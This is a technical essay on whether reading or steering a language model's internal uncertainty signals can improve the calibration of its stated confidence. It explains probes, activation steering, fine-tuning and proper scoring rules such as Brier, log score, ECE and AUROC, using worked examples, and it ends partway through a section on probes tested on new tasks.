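# Can Intervening on a Language Model's Internal Uncertainty Improve or Corrupt Its Calibration?

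## Three quantities: accuracy, internal signal and stated confidence

When a user asks a large language model how sure it is of an answer, it gives a number ("85%") or a phrase ("almost certainly"), and people use that reply to decide what to check and what to act on. The confidence it states is often too high. Researchers have found quantities inside these models that predict mistakes, sometimes far better than the models' own statements do. So they have begun altering a model's internal computation while it runs, or retraining the model, to try to bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. The same methods can also make a model sound more or less confident regardless of whether it is right.

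In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which UK city first became European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York, wrote that it was not 100% sure, and stated a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. A formula that the researchers had fitted to the model's internal state gave the York answer a score of 0.665.

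The 85 is the model's stated confidence. The 0.665 is an internal signal, a quantity read from inside the model that predicts whether its answer is right. Neither is the model's actual success rate on the question, and one wrong answer does not reveal that rate, since a model that is right 85% of the time still misses 15 times in 100. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example that includes the success rate. A model tells a physician that it is 95% confident in a diagnosis but gets that diagnosis right 40% of the time, so its stated confidence is 55 points too high. An internal signal in that model may or may not have been closer to 40%.

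To measure a success rate, researchers put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count the correct answers. Miao and Ungar drew 50 answers per question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, drew 30. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, instead averaged over whole classes of arithmetic questions. This takes less computation but is coarser, because an easy question like 10 × 10 gets the low score of two-digit multiplication in general. Even a carefully measured success rate can overstate what the model knows. If the question asks for any composite number between 1 and 100, random guessing succeeds about three times in four, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

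### Reading a model and writing to it

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and represents each token with a vector of 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

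These token probabilities are the easiest internal signal to obtain. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This product applies to one particular wording, so it can understate the model's confidence in the answer. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but a model that splits its probability evenly between them gives neither more than one half, even if it would never name another amount. Lin and colleagues wanted models to express confidence in words partly because readers need to know how uncertain the claim is, however the model phrases it.

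Grouping answers by meaning solves that problem, but it can miss uncertainty when a model keeps giving the same answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics question to which a small model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The answers alone showed no uncertainty, but the model's activations lay close to a direction that the researchers associate with uncertainty.

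A probe reads such a direction. In its usual form it is one line of arithmetic:

p = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, h is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, w is an arrow, and the probe measures how far along the arrow the point lies. To find w and b, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations and whether each answer was right, and choose the values that best predict the outcomes. Xi and colleagues did this with about 10,000 trivia questions, reading layer 24 at the last token before the answer, and the resulting probe produced York's 0.665.

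The researchers built the probe using an answer key. Its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness that a weighted sum can extract. Probing alone cannot show whether the model's own later layers use that information.

Steering takes a direction in the same space and pushes the activations along it:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the push, and the number α sets its strength. To build v, Miao and Ungar asked a model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 instructions, some encouraging caution and others confidence. For each question, they averaged the activations from runs where the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average for runs where it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over all the questions. Because each difference compares runs on the same question, the question's topic and difficulty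 largely cancel, leaving the part of the activations that varies with stated confidence. A positive α raises the confidence the model states, and a negative α lowers it.

That recipe doesn't use correctness, so applying one value of α to every question (uniform steering) doesn't distinguish the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Conditional steering sets the strength for each question based on an internal signal. Miao and Ungar also did this, using a probe's estimate of the success rate as the target for the model's stated confidence.

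Training changes a model's weights, the numbers by which its layers multiply the activations. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed while the model runs. Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned on edited copies of the model's own answers. In the York answer, they replaced 85 with 66 but kept York, because they wanted to teach the confidence and not the fact. Reinforcement learning, the other common method, scores the model's answers with a reward and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A correctness-only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so reporting confidence accurately does not increase it.

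An operator can turn steering down or off, but needs access to the activations every time the model runs. Users of a fine-tuned model get its new reports through an ordinary text interface, but can't adjust how strongly the fine-tuning affects them.

### Two places to intervene

An intervention can try to improve the internal signal, or it can act only on the step that turns that signal into words. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that such a step exists in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They showed Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, a question and its own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence rating. Steering the activations at the line break directly after the answer changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering one token later had no effect. Steering at the colon just before the rating also changed it, but at layers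 30 to 35.

Kumaran and colleagues strengthened the case by transplanting the line-break activations from a low-rated answer into a run with a high rating. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. It seems, then, that the model forms an evaluation as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves it later for the rating. Restoring the line-break activations in a run with scrambled answer tokens recovered only part of the original rating, so this is probably one of several routes to the rating. The experiments trace what drives the rating, which need not be what best predicts whether the answer is right.

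Miao and Ungar go further, concluding from their own probes that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". In their view, the model already has a good internal estimate of whether it will succeed but doesn't express it accurately in words. If so, overconfidence could be repaired by connecting stated confidence to that estimate. Their evidence comes from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with checkable answers, and their diagnosis doesn't fit some errors. Xi and colleagues found multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer however they shuffled the options. The probe still averaged 0.67 on these questions, so even a perfect readout would have conveyed misplaced confidence to the user.

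### From asking models to altering them

Work in 2022 mostly asked models about themselves. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. In the first, they put the model's proposed answer in a new prompt, had the model choose between "True" and "False", and took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. This worked reasonably well with examples in the prompt, but poorly without them. In the second, they trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, when given one trivia question the model usually got right and one it usually got wrong, that output ranked the first higher 86% of the time. The figure fell to 61% on a text-completion task. They also found that a model trained further on human preferences had badly distorted token probabilities, though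 a single rescaling largely corrected them.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after each arithmetic answer, using its accuracy on that type of question as the label. They trained it on addition and subtraction and tested it on other kinds of question. Where several answers were acceptable ("name any prime below 208"), the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess. This was the first demonstration that a model could learn to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words, but uneven transfer to new kinds of question has remained a difficulty.

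Over the next two years, studies of chat models found that their stated confidence was well above their accuracy, and researchers tried to get better estimates with prompts. In 2025, researchers turned to internal intervention. Ji and colleagues steered a direction that governs hedged wording, and found it only loosely related to how much the meaning of a model's answers varied. That year, Damani and colleagues added a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the reward in reinforcement learning. Experiments in 2026 have been more targeted. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a probe after the answer is complete to predict whether a confident answer is likely to be wrong, and only then adjust the computation that produces the confidence.

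These distinctions still matter for more capable models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 leading models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions among the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, but it solved only 9. The probabilities were still somewhat informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes is a small sample, and some of the problems shared a method of proof, but it is common for a model's stated confidence to be far too high overall and still help to rank problems by how likely the model is to solve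 them.

### What counts as an improvement

An intervention can also change the level of a model's stated confidence without changing its order across questions, or change the order without changing the level. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on question A and 30% on question B, and states 90% confidence for both.

| | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 30% | 60% |
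| Stated confidence before | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After lowering both by 30 points | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After lowering only B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Both interventions bring average confidence into line with average accuracy. Both also pass the usual test of calibration, since 60% of the answers given 60% confidence in the third row are right. But a user who sees 60% for both answers can't tell which one to check, and no longer sees the high confidence that was correct for A. Any intervention should therefore be tested on whether stated confidence still rises and falls with accuracy from question to question. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, includes this in its definition of calibration by comparing the confidence stated for a question with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at that question.

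The comparison between stated confidence and accuracy is clean only if the intervention doesn't change the answers. When Miao and Ungar had a model solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same run, stronger steering of the confidence also lowered accuracy, so both quantities changed at once. They now collect the ratings and the solutions in separate runs. Lin and colleagues scored every method against GPT-3's original answers. Li and colleagues alter only the few tokens of fixed text between the answer and the confidence, when the answer is already finished and can't change.

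## Calibration, discrimination and the scores that separate them

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Fifty are easy for it, and it gets 45 of them right (90%). The other fifty are hard, and it gets 25 right (50%), so its overall accuracy is 70%. It states 100% confidence on every easy question and 90% on every hard one. Both confidence levels are too high, but the higher one is on the questions it gets right more often.

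Now imagine three interventions that change the stated confidence and leave the answers alone. A uniform shift takes 25 points off everything. Flattening makes the model state 70%, its overall accuracy, on every question. Matching brings confidence to 90% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half. Four common scores judge the results differently:

| Confidence (easy / hard) | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
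|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1.0 / 0.9 | 0.255 | infinite | 0.25 | 0.738 |
| Shifted: 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.1925 | 0.569 | 0.15 | 0.738 |
| Flat: 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Matched: 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.509 | 0 | 0.738 |

Lower is better for every score except AUROC. Flattening improves three of the four scores, even though it removes all information about which answers a user should check.

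### Gaps and rankings

The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaging the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The original model has a gap of 0.1 on the easy half and 0.4 on the hard half, so its ECE is 0.25.

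AUROC measures discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and asks how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

The example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 1,125 pairs, the right answer comes from the easy half and the wrong one from the hard half, so the right one has the higher confidence. In another 850, both answers come from the same half and tie. Counting each tie as 0.5, the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 = 0.738. Matching can't raise the AUROC, because it uses only the difference between the halves. A higher AUROC would require telling right from wrong answers within a half.

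Neither measure can replace the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays the same if every confidence drops by 25 points or is halved. ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the flat model gets a perfect zero.

A linear probe tested in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) behaved much like the flat model. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, until it answered 63% correctly. They then compared several estimates of confidence in its answers. The probe had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55, while the average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The probe also had the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.36, but stating 63% for every answer would have scored 0.233. On this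 evidence, the probe added almost nothing to knowing the model's overall accuracy, while the token probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated.

### Why accurate probabilities score best

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could sometimes improve their ratings by predicting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would not reward this. For a single answer with stated confidence q and outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the version in use today is:

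Brier score = (q − y)²

Researchers average the Brier score over all answers. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern value.

Suppose the answer's chance of being right is p. The expected score for stating q is then:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals p. Stating any other number worsens the expected score by (q − p)². For a hard question in the example, stating 0.9 has an expected score of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, while stating 0.5 has 0.25. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only at q = p. The algebra is the same if p is the forecaster's belief rather than the true rate, which is why Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such scores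 as encouraging honest forecasts.

A small change to a proper score can make it improper. If we replace the square with the absolute difference |q − y|, the expected score becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q and decreases as q rises whenever p is above one half. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Lower is better here, so the score rewards the model for overstating its confidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that rewarding a forecaster in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome has the same fault.

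The log score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), so q = p. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this point is its only minimum. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that the log score is strictly proper in this way.

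Both scores therefore rank a perfect forecaster first. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) stress in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that they can still rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A model that stated 1.0 on the easy half of the example and 0.5 on the hard half would have a Brier score of 0.175, better than the flat model's 0.21. But its log score would be infinite, because five of the answers it gave a confidence of 1.0 are wrong.

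The Brier and log scores disagree most about forecasts near 0 and 1. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an event with a true probability of one in a thousand. The Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast greater than two in a thousand, because it depends only on the forecast's distance from the true probability. The log score gives the forecast of zero an infinite penalty. Which score is better depends on how the forecasts will be used. If people will skip all checks on an answer given 100% confidence, the log score's severity is reasonable.

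The log score is awkward in practice, though, because language models often state 100% confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those, so its log score would be infinite. Replacing 100% with a slightly lower value makes the score finite, but the score then depends on the value chosen. In the example, the original model scores 0.837 if 100% becomes 99% and 0.948 if it becomes 99.9%. Researchers who use the log score have to state their replacement value and use the same one before and after the intervention.

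### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score is the sum of three parts, one of them with a minus sign:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

Group the answers by stated confidence. Let c_k be the confidence in group k, a_k the accuracy in that group, n_k the number of answers in it, and ā the overall accuracy. Then:

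- calibration error = Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − c_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − ā)²
- outcome variance = ā(1 − ā)

This calibration error differs from ECE because it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how much accuracy varies between levels of confidence. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score.

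Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition much more briefly than Murphy did, using only two further forecasts. The first replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence, and the second gives the overall accuracy every time. In the example these are the matched and flat models, so the parts can be calculated from the first table. The original model's calibration error is its Brier score minus the matched model's, 0.255 − 0.17 = 0.085. Its resolution is the flat model's score minus the matched model's, 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. The outcome variance is the flat model's score, 0.21.

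| | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.255 |
| Shifted | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.1925 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Matched | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Siegert's subtraction also works for other scores. For the shifted model, the log score of 0.569 splits into a calibration error of 0.060, a resolution of 0.102 and an outcome term of 0.611.

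The uniform shift improves the Brier score by 0.0625 and doesn't change resolution. That gain is the square of the model's average overconfidence, 0.25². The remaining calibration error, 0.0225, comes from the overconfidence being uneven, 10 points on the easy half and 40 on the hard half, and no uniform shift can remove it. The best uniform shift is 25 points. A shift of 50 points would bring the Brier score back to 0.255 and leave the model underconfident on average. A better Brier score alone therefore doesn't show that an intervention picks out likely mistakes, because the gain may come entirely from lowering the confidence of a model that was too confident on average.

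Confidence can't go above 100%, so adding 10 points to the original model's confidence puts both halves at 100%, and AUROC drops from 0.738 to 0.5. Even a uniform shift can therefore destroy discrimination if it pushes many answers to the end of the scale.

In a note on verifying weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration afterwards, but can't add resolution. A two-line table would repair the original model's calibration by replacing 100% with 90% and 90% with 50%. Anyone with enough past answers to the same kind of question can build such a table without changing the model. Because the table takes almost no work, I expect an intervention that repairs only calibration to be compared with it. The case for changing the model's internals is stronger if doing so raises resolution, or if it keeps working on new kinds of question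 where the table fails.

Outcome variance can make Brier scores misleading when accuracy changes. If a model always states its overall accuracy, and that accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.09. Users get better answers but learn no more about which ones are wrong. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence even has a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues had to rule out that strategy when they made the Brier score part of a training reward. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when they refer to the same set of cases, which is no longer true once an intervention changes the answers.

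### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The original model's points are both below the diagonal, with the easy half slightly below it at (1.0, 0.9) and the hard half far below it at (0.9, 0.5). The uniform shift moves both points 0.25 to the left. This puts the easy half above the diagonal at (0.75, 0.9) and leaves the hard half below it at (0.65, 0.5), so the model, which was overconfident on both halves, is now underconfident on the easy one. Flattening merges the points into one on the diagonal at (0.7, 0.7). Matching puts them on the diagonal at (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5).

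Resolution appears as the vertical spread of the points, and calibration error as their distance from the diagonal. A single measure of overconfidence would miss the shift's effect on the easy half of the questions. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't show how many answers lie behind each point. The original model's two points would look the same with 98 easy questions and 2 hard ones, so the diagram should be accompanied by a histogram of stated confidence.

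### Bins, sample size and ECE

The shifted model has an ECE of 0.15 with ten bins of equal width, because 0.75 and 0.65 fall into different bins. With five bins, both fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.7, so the model's underconfidence on easy questions cancels its overconfidence on hard ones and the ECE is zero.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that averaging within bins can hide calibration error but never create it, given unlimited data. They also measured the effect on an image classifier that they had already recalibrated. With 15 bins, a common choice, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They used the root of the average squared gap, but found the same pattern with ECE.)

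Using more bins creates the opposite problem, because each bin holds fewer answers and chance alone produces gaps. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps add up instead of cancelling. On a fresh sample of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, the matched model, which is perfectly calibrated, would have an average ECE of about 0.045 by chance. A perfectly calibrated model whose 100 answers were spread evenly over ten bins would average about 0.10. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a closely related binned measure has a similar bias, which becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of answers.

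*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measures how language models' ECE varies with sample size by drawing 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from 771 test sentences. With 50 sentences, ECE averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038, so an improvement of 0.03 on a test set that small could easily be noise. With 500 sentences, it averaged 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008. That second standard deviation probably understates the variation across new data, because subsets of 500 from 771 share most of their sentences.

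ECE can also change sharply when the confidences barely move. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) treats this as one of ECE's main defects. If the flat model states 0.701 on easy questions and 0.699 on hard ones, and each value gets its own group, ECE rises from 0 to 0.199, while the Brier score only falls from 0.21 to 0.2096. AUROC also rises, from 0.5 to 0.738, because it counts a difference of 0.002 as much as one of 0.4. The rise in AUROC can be a useful sign that the model still has information to express, but no user would notice the difference between 0.701 and 0.699.

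Researchers have several ways to choose bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides 1,000 questions into 11 bins with equal numbers of answers, because some bins of equal width would be almost empty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) increases the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next.

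These methods suit token probabilities better than confidence stated in words, which clusters on a few values. Across the six main models that Dai and Wang tested, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Equal-sized bins would have to divide identical reports of "100" among several bins. Calculating accuracy separately for each common value is simpler than binning, but rare values still need to be grouped.

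Because of clumping, the measurement also depends on how the question is worded. Dai and Wang found that all the models separated right from wrong answers slightly better, relative to the difficulty of the task, when asked for a number from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100. If an intervention study changed both the scale and the activations, researchers could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

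### Letting the data set the bins

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows that an ordinary reliability diagram can change greatly with the number of bins. The same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, gave three very different curves with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The paper's alternative, CORP, assumes only that accuracy does not fall as stated confidence rises.

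The method, isotonic regression, starts with the accuracy at each distinct confidence value, in ascending order. Wherever accuracy falls from one group to the next, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined accuracy, repeating this until no decreases remain. Suppose equal numbers of answers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence have accuracies of 50%, 80%, 60% and 90%. The algorithm merges the middle two, and the curve becomes 50%, 70%, 70%, 90%. The merged groups serve as the bins, so nobody has to choose their number or position, and two researchers with the same data get the same diagram. As the sample grows, the curve converges on the true relationship, provided that relationship never decreases. Fixed bins generally don't guarantee this. Dimitriadis and colleagues also add bands around the diagonal that show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance.

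The same curve supplies the recalibrated forecast for a split like Murphy's. For Niamey the results were:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

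The European weather centre's ensemble, one of the best forecasting systems in the world, scored worse than forecasting the average frequency of rain every day (0.244). Its forecasts helped distinguish wet days from dry ones, but their miscalibration outweighed that benefit. Statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration and improved the score, but it also lowered discrimination from 0.044 to 0.030. With 86 days of data, that drop may be due to chance, but the overall score does not reveal this kind of side effect.

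CORP's discrimination score does not distinguish a reversed ranking from no ranking. If an intervention reversed the example's order, so that the model stated 50% on easy questions and 90% on hard ones, CORP would recalibrate every forecast to 70% and give a discrimination of zero. Murphy's resolution would still be 0.04, since it ignores direction, but AUROC would show the reversal by falling to 0.262. In small samples, recalibrated forecasts also score too well because they are fitted to the same outcomes used to score them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that score decompositions computed from a sample overstate what recalibration could achieve.

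### What an intervention study has to report

To show that an intervention improved calibration, and did not merely move confidence up or down, a study needs five things, each measured before and after:

- Accuracy. If the answers changed, part of any change in the Brier score comes from outcome variance, and the study should give the split.
- A strictly proper score on the same questions, with an error estimate. The matched model beats the shifted one by 0.0225 in Brier score, but on 100 questions the standard error of that difference is about 0.012, so a real test would need several hundred. The score of a constant forecast at the model's overall accuracy belongs next to it, because the HotpotQA probe looked respectable until one made that comparison.
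- Discrimination, as AUROC or resolution. This is the number that a uniform shift leaves alone and flattening destroys.
- A reliability diagram with the number of answers at each level of confidence, made with CORP or with a stated choice of bins. If the study also gives ECE, it should use the same bins throughout.
- The same measurements on unfamiliar data. Damani and colleagues tested their methods on HotpotQA and on six other datasets. The probe that had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA averaged 0.38 on the others, and its Brier score rose from 0.24 to 0.38, although the model's accuracy there was close to 54%, where a constant forecast at that accuracy would score about 0.25.

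## What internal signals reveal about correctness

The probe that performed reasonably well on HotpotQA failed on other datasets, so it was probably relying on something specific to HotpotQA. A probe weighs thousands of activations, so it can use anything that happens to accompany correct answers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model has written any code, whether its first attempt at a programming task will pass. The probe's AUROC is 0.881 on 444 tasks, but prompt length alone gives 0.657, presumably because harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions. To prevent a probe from just using length, the researchers also removed the part of every activation that prompt length could linearly predict.

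### What would count as a representation of uncertainty

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria, proposed by the philosopher Harding, for when an activation pattern counts as a representation: the activations carry information about some property, and the system uses that information to perform its task. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence (high confidence in a statement should go with low confidence in its negation), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. They treat all four as matters of degree.

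For a model's uncertainty about its own answers, these ideas suggest three tests:

- **Prediction.** The signal predicts correctness on fresh questions, and does so better than cheap clues such as prompt length.
- **Transfer.** It still predicts correctness on new kinds of task, without refitting.
- **Behaviour.** Changing it changes what the model does in the way uncertainty should. Pushing the activations toward "probably wrong" should make the model hedge or decline more often.

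A signal that passes only the prediction test can still help flag likely wrong answers to familiar questions. The behaviour test matters for claims like Miao and Ungar's that the model itself has an estimate of its success but fails to express it.

### Token probabilities, repeated answers and probes

Token probabilities are available from the run that produces the answer, but they depend on its wording. Agreement between repeated answers measures how much the meaning varies, but it requires many extra runs. A probe measures whatever in the activations best predicted correctness in its training data, so someone has to grade a set of answers before the probe can be trained.

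Liang and colleagues compared the three on the same answers. They trained a classifier on features of the meanings in 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, then activations. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Information available | TriviaQA (trivia) | PopQA (facts about people and things) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
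| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus activations | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |

The activations determine the token probabilities, which determine how often each meaning comes up. Each step can lose information about correctness but can't add any. In this experiment the losses were small, and close to zero on multiple-choice questions. All the signals weakened when the researchers kept only the model's most confident answers, but on open questions the activations added the most information for those answers. Confident errors most need correcting, so the small average gain from using activations may understate their value.

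Access to more information doesn't guarantee that a probe will find it, as the HotpotQA probe showed.

### A strong result and a weak one

Miao and Ungar report some of the best evidence for an internal estimate of success. They trained a linear probe on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (the model before any chat training) to predict the share of 50 attempts that the model would get right. The probe read layer 21 at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer. Its output had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy, and on test questions their probes explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.55). Even so, if success rates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a typical prediction would be about 23 points off.

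Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, got a much weaker result from Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model. The model answered 2,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, choosing each time from one right answer and three wrong ones. A linear probe on the activations just after the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC was 0.53, barely above guessing.

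The two main results are on different scales, but Miao and Ungar also report that their probe's readings for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91, while Kumaran's AUROC of 0.66 corresponds to a gap of about 0.58 standard deviations. The difference therefore remains when both results are put on the same scale, and several things could explain it.

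One reason for the difference is the target each probe predicts. A success rate over 50 attempts averages out luck, while a single answer is right or wrong partly by chance. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a probe that knew both success rates exactly would have an R² of 1 but an AUROC of only 0.738. The same signal can therefore produce a high R² and a modest AUROC. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the gap of 1.88 compares right answers with wrong ones.

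On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers are lucky guesses, which no probe can detect. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right, about the same accuracy as the models in Kumaran's study had on SimpleQA, and that it either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Then it knows about 47% of the answers and guesses another 13% correctly. A probe that perfectly separated knowing from guessing would have an AUROC of 0.89, so lucky guesses alone would not explain an AUROC as low as 0.66.

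How much the question reveals about its own difficulty probably matters more. The wording of a mathematics problem often shows how many steps it will take, and the prompts that Miao and Ungar print are for mathematics problems, whereas a question about an obscure date may look just like a question about a famous one. Miao and Ungar's probe worked from the question alone, where Kumaran's found almost nothing, so it may be detecting how hard the problem looks. That would still help a user, but it would not be an assessment of the particular answer. Internal signals can also predict correctness on factual questions, since Liang and colleagues reached 0.965 on PopQA, where the model answers in its own words.

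The models also differ in size and chat training, but I would put less weight on this. Liang and colleagues found similar figures for the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B on trivia (0.897 and 0.908). Gemma's activations were not hard to read in general, since Kumaran could use those from the same place in the network to predict whether the model would later withhold its answer from a user, with an AUROC of 0.94. A classifier that combined the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the probe. The model may have had little information about whether its answers to these questions were right. Running both set-ups on one model would show how much each factor contributes.

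### Probes on new tasks

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe detects more than question difficulty. For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed the direction from the model's average activations on trivia questions it got wrong to its average on those it got right. For comparison, they trained classifiers on numerical summaries of the question text produced by a separate OpenAI model. These summaries contain no information about the answering model's internal state.

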